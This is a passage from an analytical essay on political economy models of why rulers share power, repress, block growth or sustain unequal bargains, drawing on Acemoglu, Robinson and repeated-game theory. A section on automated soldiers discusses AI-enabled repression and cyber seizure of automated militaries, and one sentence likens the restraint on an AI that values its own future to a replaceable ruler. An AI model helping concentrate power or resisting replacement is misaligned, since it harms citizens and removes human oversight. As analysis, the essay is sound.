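Voting rights solve the problem of broken promises by letting poor voters set taxes in every period, including those when they could not have organized a revolt. The elite loses more this way than by sharing occasionally, so in the model it extends the vote only when temporary concessions would not prevent a revolt. The model therefore predicts, surprisingly, that people who can often rebel will receive fewer political rights than people who rarely can.

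One test comes from Russia under Tsar Alexander II, whose government created the zemstvo, an institution of local self-government, and gave peasants more representation in some districts than in others. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Castañeda Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) found that peasants got less representation where there had been more unrest in the previous decade. The researchers used the history of serfdom and religious polarization to isolate the effect of unrest from other differences between districts. The result fits the model's odd prediction. However, the paper also found that later redistribution did not follow the pattern that the model's explanation implies, so the prediction may be right for some other reason.

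The British evidence is also in dispute. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that Acemoglu and Robinson misread statements by Earl Grey when they cited them as evidence that the Reform Act of 1832 was a response to the threat of rebellion.

Even a real transfer of power may not last. In Acemoglu and Robinson's 2001 model, the elite can take power back in a coup. Voters in a very unequal country tax the rich more heavily, which gives the rich more reason to attempt a coup. Such a country may alternate between democracy and elite rule.

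### When repression is cheaper

Acemoglu adds repression to the model as a measure that always prevents revolt but costs part of the country's income each time the elite uses it. The elite represses when its own loss from doing so is less than the cost of a concession, which is 62.5 in the illustration with a live threat in 60% of periods.

Repression is even more attractive to the elite when threats are rare, because it is needed only occasionally, while democracy means giving up power permanently. Suppose the poor can organize in one period out of five, and the elite would keep 30 a period under democracy, worth 300 at δ = 0.9. If the elite instead spent its entire income of 80 on repression whenever the poor organized, it would keep nothing in the current period and an average of 64 in each later one, worth 576. An elite that takes a larger share also has more to lose from democracy. Acemoglu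 concludes that elites concede democracy at intermediate levels of inequality, since the poor have too little to gain from revolt in fairly equal countries, and the elite prefers to repress in very unequal ones.

A small concession can also backfire. In other work, Acemoglu and Robinson argue that people may take it as a sign of weakness and demand more, which can leave an elite to choose between repression and full democracy.

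Rulers can repress opposition without shooting protesters. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a study of AI and authoritarian practices, authoritarians often manipulate information because it takes fewer resources than outright repression, and they use harassment and threats to deter wider opposition. In the revolt model, these measures lower q, which means the poor can organize less often, even though they are no better off.

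A far-sighted ruler has the most to gain from such measures. If the threat is present in every period, the elite in the illustration pays 40 a period to keep the peace. Permanently removing the threat would be worth up to 400 to the elite at δ = 0.9 and up to 4,000 at δ = 0.99.

Acemoglu's lectures include a formal result of this kind, based on later work with Robinson. A small group of landowners spends money to hold power, and the citizens' strength varies from year to year. When the landowners win, they can raise their rents by imposing forced or repressed labor. Winning also tends to make power cheaper to hold the next year, and patient landowners give more weight to this benefit. In the model, more patient landowners therefore spend more on power, and labor repression prevails more often.

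In the basic version of the model, giving citizens the vote does not change how often labor repression occurs, because the landowners spend just enough extra to cancel the citizens' advantage. Democracy makes repression less common if it limits what the landowners' money can achieve, though greater patience still makes repression more likely. The landowners protect their position by buying power over people, whereas the optimists assume that an elite with a long horizon will do so by treating people well.

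### Dividing opponents and paying supporters

A ruler can also weaken a threat by sharing with only some of the people who pose it. Suppose two groups of equal size each get 10 a period and would each get 30 after a revolt. A revolt is possible in every period but succeeds only if both groups take part. If the groups act as one, the ruler has to give each of them 30. If they decide separately, he can give one group slightly more than 30 and leave the other at 10, because the neglected group cannot revolt alone. He then gives them about 40 in total instead of 60. Divide and rule fails if the groups can hold each other to an alliance, so the ruler has reason to encourage distrust between them.

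Selectorate theory applies similar reasoning to the people who keep a leader in office. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed it in a 2003 book, and *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) restates their model. The selectorate is everyone with some influence over the choice of leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The leader can spend his budget on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private goods for the coalition. A challenger makes a rival offer, and the leader loses office if even one member of his coalition prefers it.

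The size of the coalition a leader needs determines who benefits from his spending. For example, a leader with 50 to spend in a country of 1,000 people can build something worth 1 to each person, or pay his supporters. If he needs ten supporters, he can give them 5 each, so he pays them. If he needs 500, he can give them only 0.1 each, so he builds the project instead.

Even a ruler's supporters may get little if he can easily replace them. Suppose a ruler collects 100 a period and needs ten supporters from a selectorate of 1,000. A challenger can offer ten people the whole 100, but only once. After that, he will pick ten people at random from the selectorate and pay them what the old ruler paid, so a defector has only a 1% chance of a lasting place in the coalition. With a discount factor of δ = 0.5, the ruler must pay his coalition about 50 a period to keep it loyal. With δ = 0.9, about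 10 is enough, because patient supporters care more about keeping their places. A longer horizon therefore lets the ruler keep about 90 instead of 50, and the other 990 people get nothing in either case.

### When citizens can remove the ruler

The strongest theorem on the optimists' side instead assumes that the leader is easy to replace. Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2008), in *Political Economy of Mechanisms*, study a self-interested politician who controls everything the citizens produce. In each period the citizens work, the politician decides how much of the output to take, and the citizens vote on whether to keep him. He could take all of it, but the citizens would then remove him and he would get nothing afterwards.

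He refrains if the value of his present and future income from office, or rents, is at least as great as the value of everything he could seize now. If he counts every coin equally and receives a constant rent x out of an output of Y, the condition is

x/(1 − δ) ≥ Y, or x ≥ (1 − δ)Y.

Acemoglu (2017) derives a rule of this form in *Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9*. When output is 100, a politician with δ = 0.9 needs at least 10, and one with δ = 0.99 needs only 1. These proportions are the same as in the coalition example, but here the citizens keep the difference, because patience benefits whichever side can replace the other.

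The 2008 theorem describes the best arrangement for citizens over time. At first they produce less than would otherwise be efficient, because extra output gives the politician more to steal. They also promise him larger rewards later. A reward promised for his tenth year discourages theft in all nine years before it, so paying him later deters more theft for the same money. If he is at least as patient as the citizens, his expected rewards eventually grow large enough that they can produce efficiently without tempting him to steal. They never remove him, because the prospect of a long career keeps him from stealing.

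The politician still collects rents, and he can be very rich even in an efficient economy, because the theorem concerns wasted output, not equality. But the citizens do far better than Olson's taxpayers do when the ruler sets taxes to maximize revenue.

This result depends on several assumptions. The most important is that citizens can remove the politician after any abuse, without loss to themselves or resistance from his soldiers. All citizens in the model have the same interests, so they agree on when to remove him and he cannot turn them against each other. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore let a randomly chosen citizen make the decision. Citizens must also consider his whole record, because the distortions never disappear if they apply the same fixed standard at every election. The theorem describes the equilibrium that is best for citizens, and does not imply that a real society would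 reach it.

The condition on patience is also hard to meet. The rulers in Papaioannou and van Zanden's sample faced a substantial risk of losing office each year. If much of that risk comes from coups or illness rather than from a ruler's own conduct, he will probably be less patient than citizens who expect to live for decades. The theorem then implies that distortions last forever.

In an earlier version, *Markets Versus Governments* (Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski, 2006), citizens cannot remove the ruler but can punish him by ceasing to work. This threat restrains him in much the same way, but it is less believable because both sides would gain from calling off the strike once it had begun. In both versions the ruler behaves well because citizens can withdraw something he needs. An AI system that valued its future would be in a similar position if people could replace it at any time,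 but not if they could neither replace it nor deprive it of anything.

Citizens also need to know when the politician has cheated. Ales, Maziero and Yared (2012), in *A Theory of Political and Economic Cycles*, consider a policymaker when only he knows how much money the government has and how much of it he takes. When taxes rise, citizens cannot tell whether the budget is tight or he is stealing, so they have to reward him for low taxes and punish him for high ones, even when high taxes are not his fault. A long run of bad luck eventually reduces his promised rewards so far that he is tempted to seize everything. Households expect this and invest less.

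The distortions therefore never disappear, however small the hidden shocks are. They would disappear in the long run without the hidden information, and a policymaker who could bind himself to his promises would never cause them. If the hidden shocks are large, citizens also do best by replacing policymakers from time to time, because relying on rewards alone would cost too much. But replacement shortens a policymaker's horizon and makes him more tempted to steal while he can.

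Ales and colleagues connect this to the fall in commodity prices in the late 1970s and early 1980s, which left many African governments short of money. After copper prices collapsed, President Kaunda of Zambia nationalized several milling companies and imposed price controls. Investment in Zambia fell by 17% between 1988 and 1991. They also find that, in developing countries, commodity price shocks that reduce income and investment shorten leaders' time in office. This evidence is consistent with the model but does not show that hidden information is the cause.

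### Automated soldiers and officials

A human ruler needs other people to carry out his orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this restrains governments. Soldiers and police may overthrow a government, or let others do so, if it does too much harm to the part of the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, individually or as whole organizations. AI could weaken both restraints by automating much of their work. Advanced surveillance might also let a government predict unrest and stop it before it had any effect.

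*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same concern about the winning coalition. Even dictators currently rely on supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings. A dictator whose army and police were drones and robots, designed to follow orders with total loyalty, could suppress uprisings without human supporters. The paper cites a longer analysis by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of whether a small group could use AI to seize power.

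Such a force would weaken nearly every reason to share that these models contain. The ruler could repress people more cheaply, people would be able to organize less often, and he would need fewer supporters. An election might no longer remove him. In the illustration with a live threat in 60% of periods, the elite pays 62.5 for peace each time. If machines cut the cost of repression from 70 to 5, the elite would stop sharing.

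*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because the technology is mobile. AI agents have no feelings that would make them fear punishment or support a regime, so "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, and they could break the law or act against the government. If AI also reduces the need for human labor, more and more citizens will become redundant and disaffected.

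A ruler needs his machines to follow orders reliably, however, not to be loyal to him, so the objection is strongest where it concerns control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyberattack could disable a country's military power or give the attacker control of it. A ruler with an automated army might therefore depend on a few engineers instead of many officers, or on the AI system itself. That could make him very insecure, but it would not restore citizens' bargaining power, since whoever took over the machines could use them in the same way. Disaffected citizens endanger him only if they can still organize and have some means of resisting.

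People have more leverage before such a force exists, because the ruler still needs them to design, build and command it. But he could easily break a promise to keep sharing afterwards. In the revolt illustration, if people knew that the current threat would be their last, accepting his offer would be worth at most 280 to them (100 now and 20 a period after that), while a revolt would still be worth 600. If they saw the change coming, they would therefore have reason to revolt before it was complete, and he would have reason to hide it or finish quickly. To prevent this conflict, he would have to give them something that lasted, and voting rights might not be enough unless they included control over the machines.

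## Why a long-lasting ruler may block growth to keep power

Many rulers, including some whose families held power for generations, have kept out railways, schools and new industries. They did so even though a ruler who taxes output has a reason to welcome these things, because they give him more to tax.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2019), in *Rents and Economic Development*, look for an explanation in a country's institutions, meaning its laws and informal rules. They call economic institutions inclusive if they offer incentives and opportunities to a broad cross-section of society, and extractive if they don't. A patent system that gives any inventor the same protection for the same fee is inclusive. A telephone monopoly that the government sells intact to one businessman, as Mexico's did in 1990, is extractive. By this definition, a closed market can be extractive even if nobody takes anything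 by force.

Acemoglu and Robinson call political institutions inclusive if power is widely shared and the state is strong enough to enforce its rules. If either condition fails, they call them extractive, so the label covers very weak governments as well as dictatorships. They argue that extractive political institutions produce extractive economic ones, and that elites never create inclusive institutions willingly. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded them and Simon Johnson the economics prize for research on how political institutions shape the wealth of nations.

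North and South Korea had similar incomes in 1945. Income per person is now about 20 times as high in the South, and people there live ten years longer. Ignorance among North Korea's rulers is a poor explanation for this gap, because they have had decades to see the results and watched China abandon a similar system after 1978. They don't obviously lack a long horizon either, since the Kim family has twice passed power from father to son.

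### The political replacement effect

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers block growth when it would make them easier to replace. They call this the political replacement effect. In their model, a ruler takes a fixed share of output as tax and decides whether to allow an innovation, which can be a new technology or a reform such as better courts. The innovation costs him nothing, raises his revenue and pleases the citizens, but it also causes upheaval that erodes his advantages over challengers. New industries may enrich a rival class, or unrest may break out where he has not stationed troops. He may also lack the skills to rule an industrial country, even if he ruled an agricultural one well.

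If α is output after the innovation divided by output before it, he allows the innovation when

α × (chance of keeping power if he allows it) ≥ chance of keeping power if he blocks it.

As an illustration, suppose the innovation raises output by 10%, so α = 1.1. Let μ be the ruler's advantage over challengers after the innovation, and suppose his advantage is three times as large if nothing changes. In the model, his chance of keeping power is then ½ + μ if he innovates and ½ + 3μ − 0.1 if he blocks, up to a maximum of 1. (He loses the 0.1 because citizens are more willing to replace a ruler who holds back growth.)

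| Ruler's advantage, μ | Keeps power if he innovates | Keeps power if he blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | Innovates |
| 0.2 | 70% | 100% | Blocks |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | Innovates |

A ruler blocks growth when he has a moderate advantage over rivals, because he is then safe only as long as nothing changes. If he had no advantage, he would have to innovate or citizens would probably replace him, and if his advantage were very large, he could innovate safely.

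Acemoglu and Robinson find that rulers are more likely to block growth when power brings them income that growth would not increase, such as rents from old estates. They are less likely to block it when workers are educated enough to make new industry very productive, or when a foreign enemy might invade a backward country.

In the basic model, a patient ruler blocks growth in the same circumstances as an impatient one. Innovation multiplies the ruler's future revenue and changes his chance of surviving to collect it. How these two effects compare does not depend on how much he values the future, so the condition above has no discount factor. If he also receives a fixed income from his estates, the paper's formula implies that patience makes him more willing to innovate, because tax revenue grows with each innovation and the estate income does not.

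### How patience can turn a ruler against growth

Robinson's *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) calls an elite predatory if it does not promote development. In his model, an elite can become more predatory as it values the future more and as its share of the economy grows. Both findings contradict Olson's prediction that a long horizon and an encompassing interest improve a ruler's behavior. The original 1999 version also links predation to low income and high inequality.

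Patience could lead a ruler to block growth, as a simple example shows. Suppose a ruler collects 10 each period and is completely safe. A reform would raise his revenue to 15 but add a 2% risk each period of losing power and all future revenue. If δ is the weight he gives to next period's revenue relative to this period's, blocking the reform is worth 10/(1 − δ) to him and allowing it is worth 15/(1 − 0.98δ). At δ = 0.5, allowing it is worth more, at 29 compared with 20. At δ = 0.99, it is worth less, at 503 compared with 1,000. He prefers to block the reform when δ is above about 0.96. At δ = 0.999, he would turn down even a tenfold increase in revenue at the same risk.

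Robinson's own model has two groups of equal size. The elite receives a share a of the country's income and pays for public investment, such as roads. Investment raises output, but it also makes it easier for the other group to organize and take power. If that happens, the two groups exchange places. The elite keeps investing until

a × (output gained from one more coin) = 1 + δ × (added risk of losing power) × (value of ruling − value of being ruled).

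The left side is what the elite gains from the coin. The right side is the coin itself plus the expected loss from the added political danger. Patience increases that loss because the elite gives more weight to next period and because ruling brings a larger income in every period after that.

The elite's share a has two opposing effects. A larger share gives the elite more of the benefit of each road, as Olson said, but it also gives the elite more to lose. Suppose output is 100, the elite is spending 10 on public investment, and it has a 5% chance of losing power each period. One more coin of spending would add 0.2 percentage points to that risk. This table shows how much the coin would have to add to output before the elite would spend it:

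| Elite's share of income | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.70 | 1.97 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 2.52 |

The country as a whole would gain from investing any coin that added more than 1. An impatient elite is more willing to invest when its share is larger, which fits Olson's theory. The pattern reverses for a patient elite, which is most reluctant to invest when it owns nearly everything.

### The assumptions behind the reversal

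Robinson assumes that development makes rulers easier to overthrow, whereas one might assume that prosperity keeps people content. He tests his assumption by extending the model so that the excluded group must take resources out of production to contest power. With growth, rebels have to give up more production. But growth can also make each unit of resources they use more effective, so it may still weaken the regime.

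The reversal also requires holding power to be very profitable. If the elite's share is small enough, the other group does not want to take over, and increasing the elite's share then leads to better policy.

The effect of patience depends most on the assumption about timing. In the basic model, a road raises output immediately and lasts for only one period, but the political danger it creates comes later. A more patient elite therefore gives more weight to the danger but no more to the benefit. When Robinson lets public capital pay off later, patience also gives the elite more reason to invest, and he treats which effect is stronger as an empirical question. This is a serious qualification, because most roads and schools last for decades.

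The result of the numerical illustration depends on the ruler's initial risk of losing power. If reform raised that risk from 10% to 12% each period, even a perfectly patient ruler would choose it, because it would be worth 125 to him, compared with 100 without it. With these revenues and the same two-point rise in risk, a patient ruler would reject reform only if his initial risk were below 4%. The rulers in Papaioannou and van Zanden's sample lost office at a rate of about 11% a year, so they would have accepted the reform.

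The ruler's choice also depends on whether the danger is temporary. An extremely patient ruler cares mostly about his total chance of ever losing power, and he would accept a chance of up to one-third in exchange for 50% more revenue. A reform that carried a 2% risk per period for only ten periods would give him a total risk of about 18%, so he would go ahead with it. If the risk never ended, he would be certain to lose power eventually.

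A long horizon is therefore most likely to set a ruler against growth when he is very secure under the existing order and growth would permanently endanger his position. A ruler who is safe whatever happens can let the economy grow, but he may not share the gains. Robinson also considers an elite that can change how assets are divided between itself and another group. The elite takes more of the other group's assets and invests more in public goods when that group can do little to affect who holds power, but it gives assets away when power is easier to contest. Acemoglu (2005), in *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, reaches the related conclusion that rulers who are very hard to replace tax so heavily that citizens stop investing.

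### Why the two sides cannot strike a bargain

If growth would make the country richer, the gains should be enough to compensate the ruler for the risk of losing power and still leave everyone better off. Under the Coase theorem, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will not pass up a gain they could share. In the illustration at δ = 0.99, the ruler would accept reform if he were guaranteed a pension of about 7.5 a period after losing power. The extra revenue is 5 a period for as long as he rules, and his subjects would presumably gain as well.

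But the ruler would need the pension only after losing the power to make anyone pay it. The new rulers would have no reason to keep their predecessors' promise, and they would control the courts. In *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003), Acemoglu argues that this commitment problem is why societies often fail to make bargains that would benefit everyone. Whoever holds power cannot sign a binding contract about how to use it, because no higher authority exists to enforce it.

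The ruler's promises are not credible either, because he could offer to leave new factories alone and then tax them heavily once they were built. In Robinson's basic model, a gift today also cannot keep him safe, for the same reason that temporary concessions may fail to prevent a revolt.

Britain's landowners kept enough power to defend their own position, which was more reliable than a promise. They controlled Parliament before industrialization and gave up power gradually, through reforms in 1832, 1867 and 1884. The House of Lords protected their interests until the Liberal government that followed the election of 1906. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this security is one reason the landowners did not resist industrialization, even though it reduced the value of their land.

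Continued dealings can sometimes take the place of a contract. Robinson notes that his model has another equilibrium, in which the elite invests more and the other group declines to take power, because each expects retaliation if it breaks the arrangement. In what Acemoglu calls a consensually strong state, citizens who could easily replace the ruler accept high taxes as long as he spends enough of the money on public goods. Both sides must be patient and trust the system for removing politicians.

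### Railways, roads and dictators' fortunes

In 1850, Britain had 9,797 kilometers of railway and the United States had 14,518, while Austria-Hungary had 1,357 and Russia only 501. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron wrote that Austria-Hungary's rulers saw railways as "carriers of the dreaded revolution." Russia's government began to support industry after losing the Crimean War, which fits the idea that foreign threats discourage rulers from blocking growth. The new industrial cities then brought unrest that culminated in the 1905 Revolution, so the tsars' fears were reasonable. Britain's industrial output per person was less than twice Russia's in 1750 but nearly six times Russia's by 1913. Acemoglu and Robinson present their account of these differences as an interpretation and accept that it needs statistical testing.

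Robinson found similar behavior among twentieth-century dictators. Zaire had about 90,000 miles of roads at independence but only 6,000 usable miles by the late 1970s, under President Mobutu. Haiti's road network shrank from 500 miles in 1959 to 370 in 1969 under François Duvalier. These declines could also have resulted from theft and neglect, since Mobutu set aside 17% to 22% of the government's budget for his personal use in the 1970s. Cameroon is a clearer case because President Ahidjo always refused to pave the road between the country's two largest cities, apparently to limit the economic power of the Bamiléké people and the south more generally.

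Robinson also looked at rulers who owned much of their countries and should therefore have had an encompassing interest. Rafael Trujillo eventually controlled about 85% of the Dominican economy, and at his death his fortune exceeded the country's annual output. He avoided building roads to rural villages. The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua from 1937 to 1979 and owned about a third of its economy. Income per person grew by 0.8% a year under their rule, the lowest rate in Latin America.

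By contrast, Robinson found no evidence that the leaders of South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore during their rapid growth had comparable business empires or, with a possible exception in Singapore, plans for a dynasty. The claim about dynasties now looks weak, because Chiang Kai-shek's son became president of Taiwan in 1978 and Lee Kuan Yew's son became prime minister of Singapore in 2004. Robinson also leaves out state-owned businesses, which were important in both countries and could have given their leaders a large stake in total output.

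Robinson's examples show that a ruler who owns most of a country and passes it to his children may still choose bad policies. They can't show how often long horizons cause bad policy, because he chose well-known cases and nobody can observe how long a dictator expected to rule. Robinson acknowledges the second problem, but argues from the historical record that the Somozas and Duvaliers felt secure for many years.

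### Colonial institutions and forced labor

Rich countries can afford better courts, so comparing them with poor countries cannot easily show that extractive institutions cause poverty. In 2001, Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson tried to separate cause from effect by studying 64 former European colonies. They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where few of them died of disease, and set up institutions there that protected their own property. Where many died, colonizers were more likely to set up institutions for extracting wealth, and these often survived independence. They therefore used early settlers' death rates to isolate differences in institutions that today's incomes could not have caused. They estimated that making property as secure in Nigeria as in Chile could eventually increase Nigeria's income as much as sevenfold.

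The economist David Albouy objected in 2012 that the death rates in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* were unreliable. The study had assigned 36 of the 64 countries rates from other countries, and it combined figures for soldiers on campaign, laborers and bishops. When he corrected for these problems, the link between settler deaths and property rights was no longer robust. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2012) replied that he had discarded almost 60% of their sample, including all of Latin America, and had coded campaigns inconsistently. They found that limiting the influence of extreme death rates made their results stronger.

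The criticism casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on the idea that institutions matter. The study indicates that extraction can impoverish a country long after it begins, but it doesn't test whether the colonizers who chose extraction had short or long horizons.

From 1573 to 1812, Spain required more than 200 indigenous communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a system called the mita. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), the economist Melissa Dell compared Peruvian districts on either side of the system's boundary. Almost two centuries after the mita ended, household consumption was about 25% lower in the former mita districts, and the share of children with stunted growth was about 6 percentage points higher.

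Dell's explanation gives the optimists some support. Spain limited the growth of large estates inside the mita area, partly because landowners would have competed with the mines for labor. Outside the area, landowners with secure, lasting property had reason to press for roads, which also helped the people who lived nearby. These landowners exploited their own workers, but their long-term stake in the land seems to have left their areas better off than those the state used as a source of labor.

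Spain could also expect to rule Peru for a long time, and it kept the mita for nearly 240 years. The damage to these districts was evidently not enough to make Spain end it, since the silver came from elsewhere and the communities bore most of the harm.

### Growth under one-party rule in China

China is the most important evidence that secure, far-sighted rulers do not always block growth. The Communist Party has ruled since 1949, allows no organized opposition and clearly plans to stay in power. After 1978 it let farming households keep what they produced beyond their obligations to the state, and later opened much of the economy to private business and foreign trade. According to World Bank figures, the economy then grew by an average of more than 9% a year for about four decades, and some 800 million people escaped extreme poverty.

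The replacement effect does not require a ruler to block growth, because a sufficiently entrenched ruler has little to fear from it. A ruling party could also allow new industries while keeping control of the army, the courts and the press. South Korea's Park Chung-hee did something similar. According to Acemoglu, he used state resources to help large family-owned companies industrialize, as long as they did not threaten his power.

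Still, China's success is not enough reason to conclude that its rulers allowed growth because they felt secure. The same party kept farmers in collectives until 1978, even after a famine between 1959 and 1961 killed tens of millions of people. It was not obviously less secure or less interested in the distant future in those years. Policy changed after Mao's death, when new leaders took a different view of what would strengthen the country and the party. Acemoglu and Robinson note that peasants had also begun to abandon collective farming on their own before the government changed the system nationally.

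## What repeated games say about cooperation and fair shares

People who expect to keep dealing with each other can sometimes enforce a bargain without a court, by punishing whoever breaks it. Game theorists study this with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice round after round. Hall used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to argue that looking further ahead makes an agent more honest.

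### When patience makes cheating unprofitable

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the most common version, both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In any single round, a player therefore scores more by defecting, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, while one who cheats gets 5 now and 1 in every later round. Cooperation is at least as good if

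3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14, so two selfish players who look far enough ahead can keep cooperating. This is the simplest form of the optimistic argument, and it is correct within this game.

But patience doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to defect forever, neither gains by cooperating alone, however patient they are. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Cooperation also requires an uncertain ending. If both know which round is the last, they will defect in it because nothing comes afterwards. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

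### Almost any division can last

Mutual cooperation is only one of many patterns that patient players can sustain. Game theorists knew this in the 1950s, before anyone had published a proof, so they called it the folk theorem. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) proved a version for players who discount the future. If two players are patient enough, any feasible division that gives each of them more than their fallback payoff can be the average outcome of an equilibrium.

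In their proof, the players enforce a division by following an agreed pattern until someone departs from it. Each player then holds the other's payoff as low as possible for a fixed number of rounds before returning to the pattern. If either player stops punishing early, the punishment starts over. It lasts long enough to cancel the gain from cheating, but is short enough that both players prefer completing it to giving up on the agreement. The threat is therefore credible even though punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff.

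The theorem assumes that players can see what the others have done and that the game has no fixed end. It also assumes that both players will be there in the next round, so it doesn't cover a player who can eliminate the other. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add the condition that payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can reward those who carry out a punishment. They give an example in which three players always receive identical payoffs. Any two of them could hold the third to 0, but no credible arrangement keeps the average payoff below ¼, because the punishers suffer as much as the victim. Identical payoffs are the extreme case of an encompassing interest, and few rulers share their subjects' fortunes so completely.

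Suppose a stronger and a weaker party together produce 100 a year, which they can divide in any way, and the weaker party could secure 10 alone. If the stronger party could secure nothing alone, the weaker party can end up with anything from 10 to 100. An even split can last, and so can one that gives the weaker party only 11. If the stronger party could secure 80 alone, the weaker party's range shrinks to between 10 and 20, and an even split is no longer possible. More patience on both sides makes more of the divisions within each range sustainable, but doesn't change the range.

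Unfair divisions can require more patience than fair ones. Suppose Ann and Ben play the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Ben always cooperates, but Ann defects in every second round, so she averages 4 and he averages 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. Ben is most tempted to defect when Ann cooperates, because he could take 5 instead of 3. He keeps cooperating only if his discount factor (δ) is at least about 0.84, while Ann's needs to be only about 0.37. At δ = 0.7, they can sustain equal cooperation but not this arrangement, and at δ = 0.9 they can sustain either. If Ben is patient enough, he puts up with the unfair division because averaging 1.5 is better than the 1 per round he would get if both defected.

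The folk theorem gives a more exact condition than Waser's forum post for when people will submit to slavery. A very unequal arrangement can be as stable as a fair one if the weaker party would do even worse without it.

### What people do in the laboratory

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers in which 2,415 people played the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the repeated games, a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued, so the chance of another round served as the discount factor δ. People played several games in a row, usually with a new partner each time.

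The chance of another round affects cooperation more as people gain experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 10% to 90% increases cooperation in the opening round by 13 percentage points in a person's first game, 39 points in the seventh, and 61 points in the fifteenth. By the seventh game, 49% of people opened by cooperating when δ was high enough to sustain cooperation, compared with 14% when it wasn't.

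A longer horizon makes people more cooperative, but about half still defected when cooperation could have lasted. One reason is that cooperating is risky if the other player might not. The threshold of 0.5 applies to a player who is sure that the other will cooperate until provoked. A player who thinks the other is equally likely to do that or to always defect needs a δ of at least 0.6. In the seventh game, 56% of people opened by cooperating when δ was above this stricter kind of threshold, compared with 16% when it was below. Cooperation became very common only where it was the better choice even if the other player seemed quite likely to defect.

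People were also 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate with a new partner if their previous one had opened by cooperating. Two groups with the same horizon could therefore develop different habits depending on what happened in their first few games.

Most people used simple strategies. Some always defected, some cooperated until the other player first defected, and others played tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. These three strategies accounted for most behavior in 15 of the 17 treatments in which researchers had identified strategies. Both players in these games had the same options and payoffs, so mutual cooperation was also the fair outcome. We can therefore infer little from these results about what happens when one side is stronger.

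### The advantage of being more patient

The stronger party is often also the more patient one. A ruler with full granaries can wait longer for a deal than farmers who must eat this winter. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, calculated how much such a difference affects each side's share. In his model, one player proposes how to divide a pie. The other accepts, or refuses and makes a counterproposal one period later, and they take turns until they agree.

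Let x be the share that player 1 asks for when proposing, and y the share that player 2 asks for. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless, so

1 − x = δ2 × y and 1 − y = δ1 × x.

Solving these gives player 1, as the first proposer, a share of

x = (1 − δ2)/(1 − δ1δ2).

Rubinstein proved that only one division is an equilibrium if threats must be credible. If both players have a discount factor of 0.9, the first proposer gets about 53%. If player 1 is more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 to player 2's 0.9, player 1 gets about 92% when proposing first and about 91% when proposing second. In Rubinstein's other case, where players lose a fixed amount with each round of delay, a first proposer who loses less than the other player gets the entire pie.

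Neither player in this model can use force, yet a split of 92 to 8 would pass the stricter of the two fairness tests, unless players count as equal bargainers only when they are equally patient.

The model also reverses part of the optimistic argument. A longer horizon makes a player less willing to cheat on a bargain, but it also lets that player hold out for a better one. Since δ depends on a player's chance of still being around to receive later payoffs, rulers can demand a larger share when their own position becomes more secure or their subjects' lives become more precarious.

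Real bargainers respond to patience much less than those in Rubinstein's model. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) varied patience by moving one person's payment back by a week and the other's by a month each time a pair failed to agree. Those who faced the shorter delay got better terms, but on average by less than 3.5% of the pie. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits. The advantage was no longer statistically significant when everyone had to wait an extra week for any payment.

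An earlier study with unequal discount factors, *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, found that fairness, learning and rational calculation all affected the outcome. Its model fitted the data best when it included a bias toward refusing unequal offers. But laboratory bargainers don't face hunger if talks fail, so these small effects may understate how much patience matters when a ruler bargains with poor farmers.

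Two sides with different horizons can also trade across time. In an experiment reported in *Coordination with Differential Time Preferences* (Agranov, Kim and Yariv), impatient players tended to take the better payoff in the first few rounds and patient players took it afterwards. Each side gains, given how it values the future, but the patient side ends up with the permanent advantage. *Repeated Games with Differential Time Preferences* (Lehrer and Pauzner, 1999) proves that such trades widen the range of payoffs the players could achieve together, although many of the trades cannot last, however patient the players are. An impatient player that has already taken its better payoffs may have little reason to honor the rest of the deal.

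### Extortion by a player who appears to cooperate

In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered that one player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can control how the two players' payoffs are related. *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief* (2013) quotes them as writing that a player can "enforce a unilateral claim to an unfair share of rewards." To do this, the player only has to cooperate with a probability that depends on what happened in the previous round.

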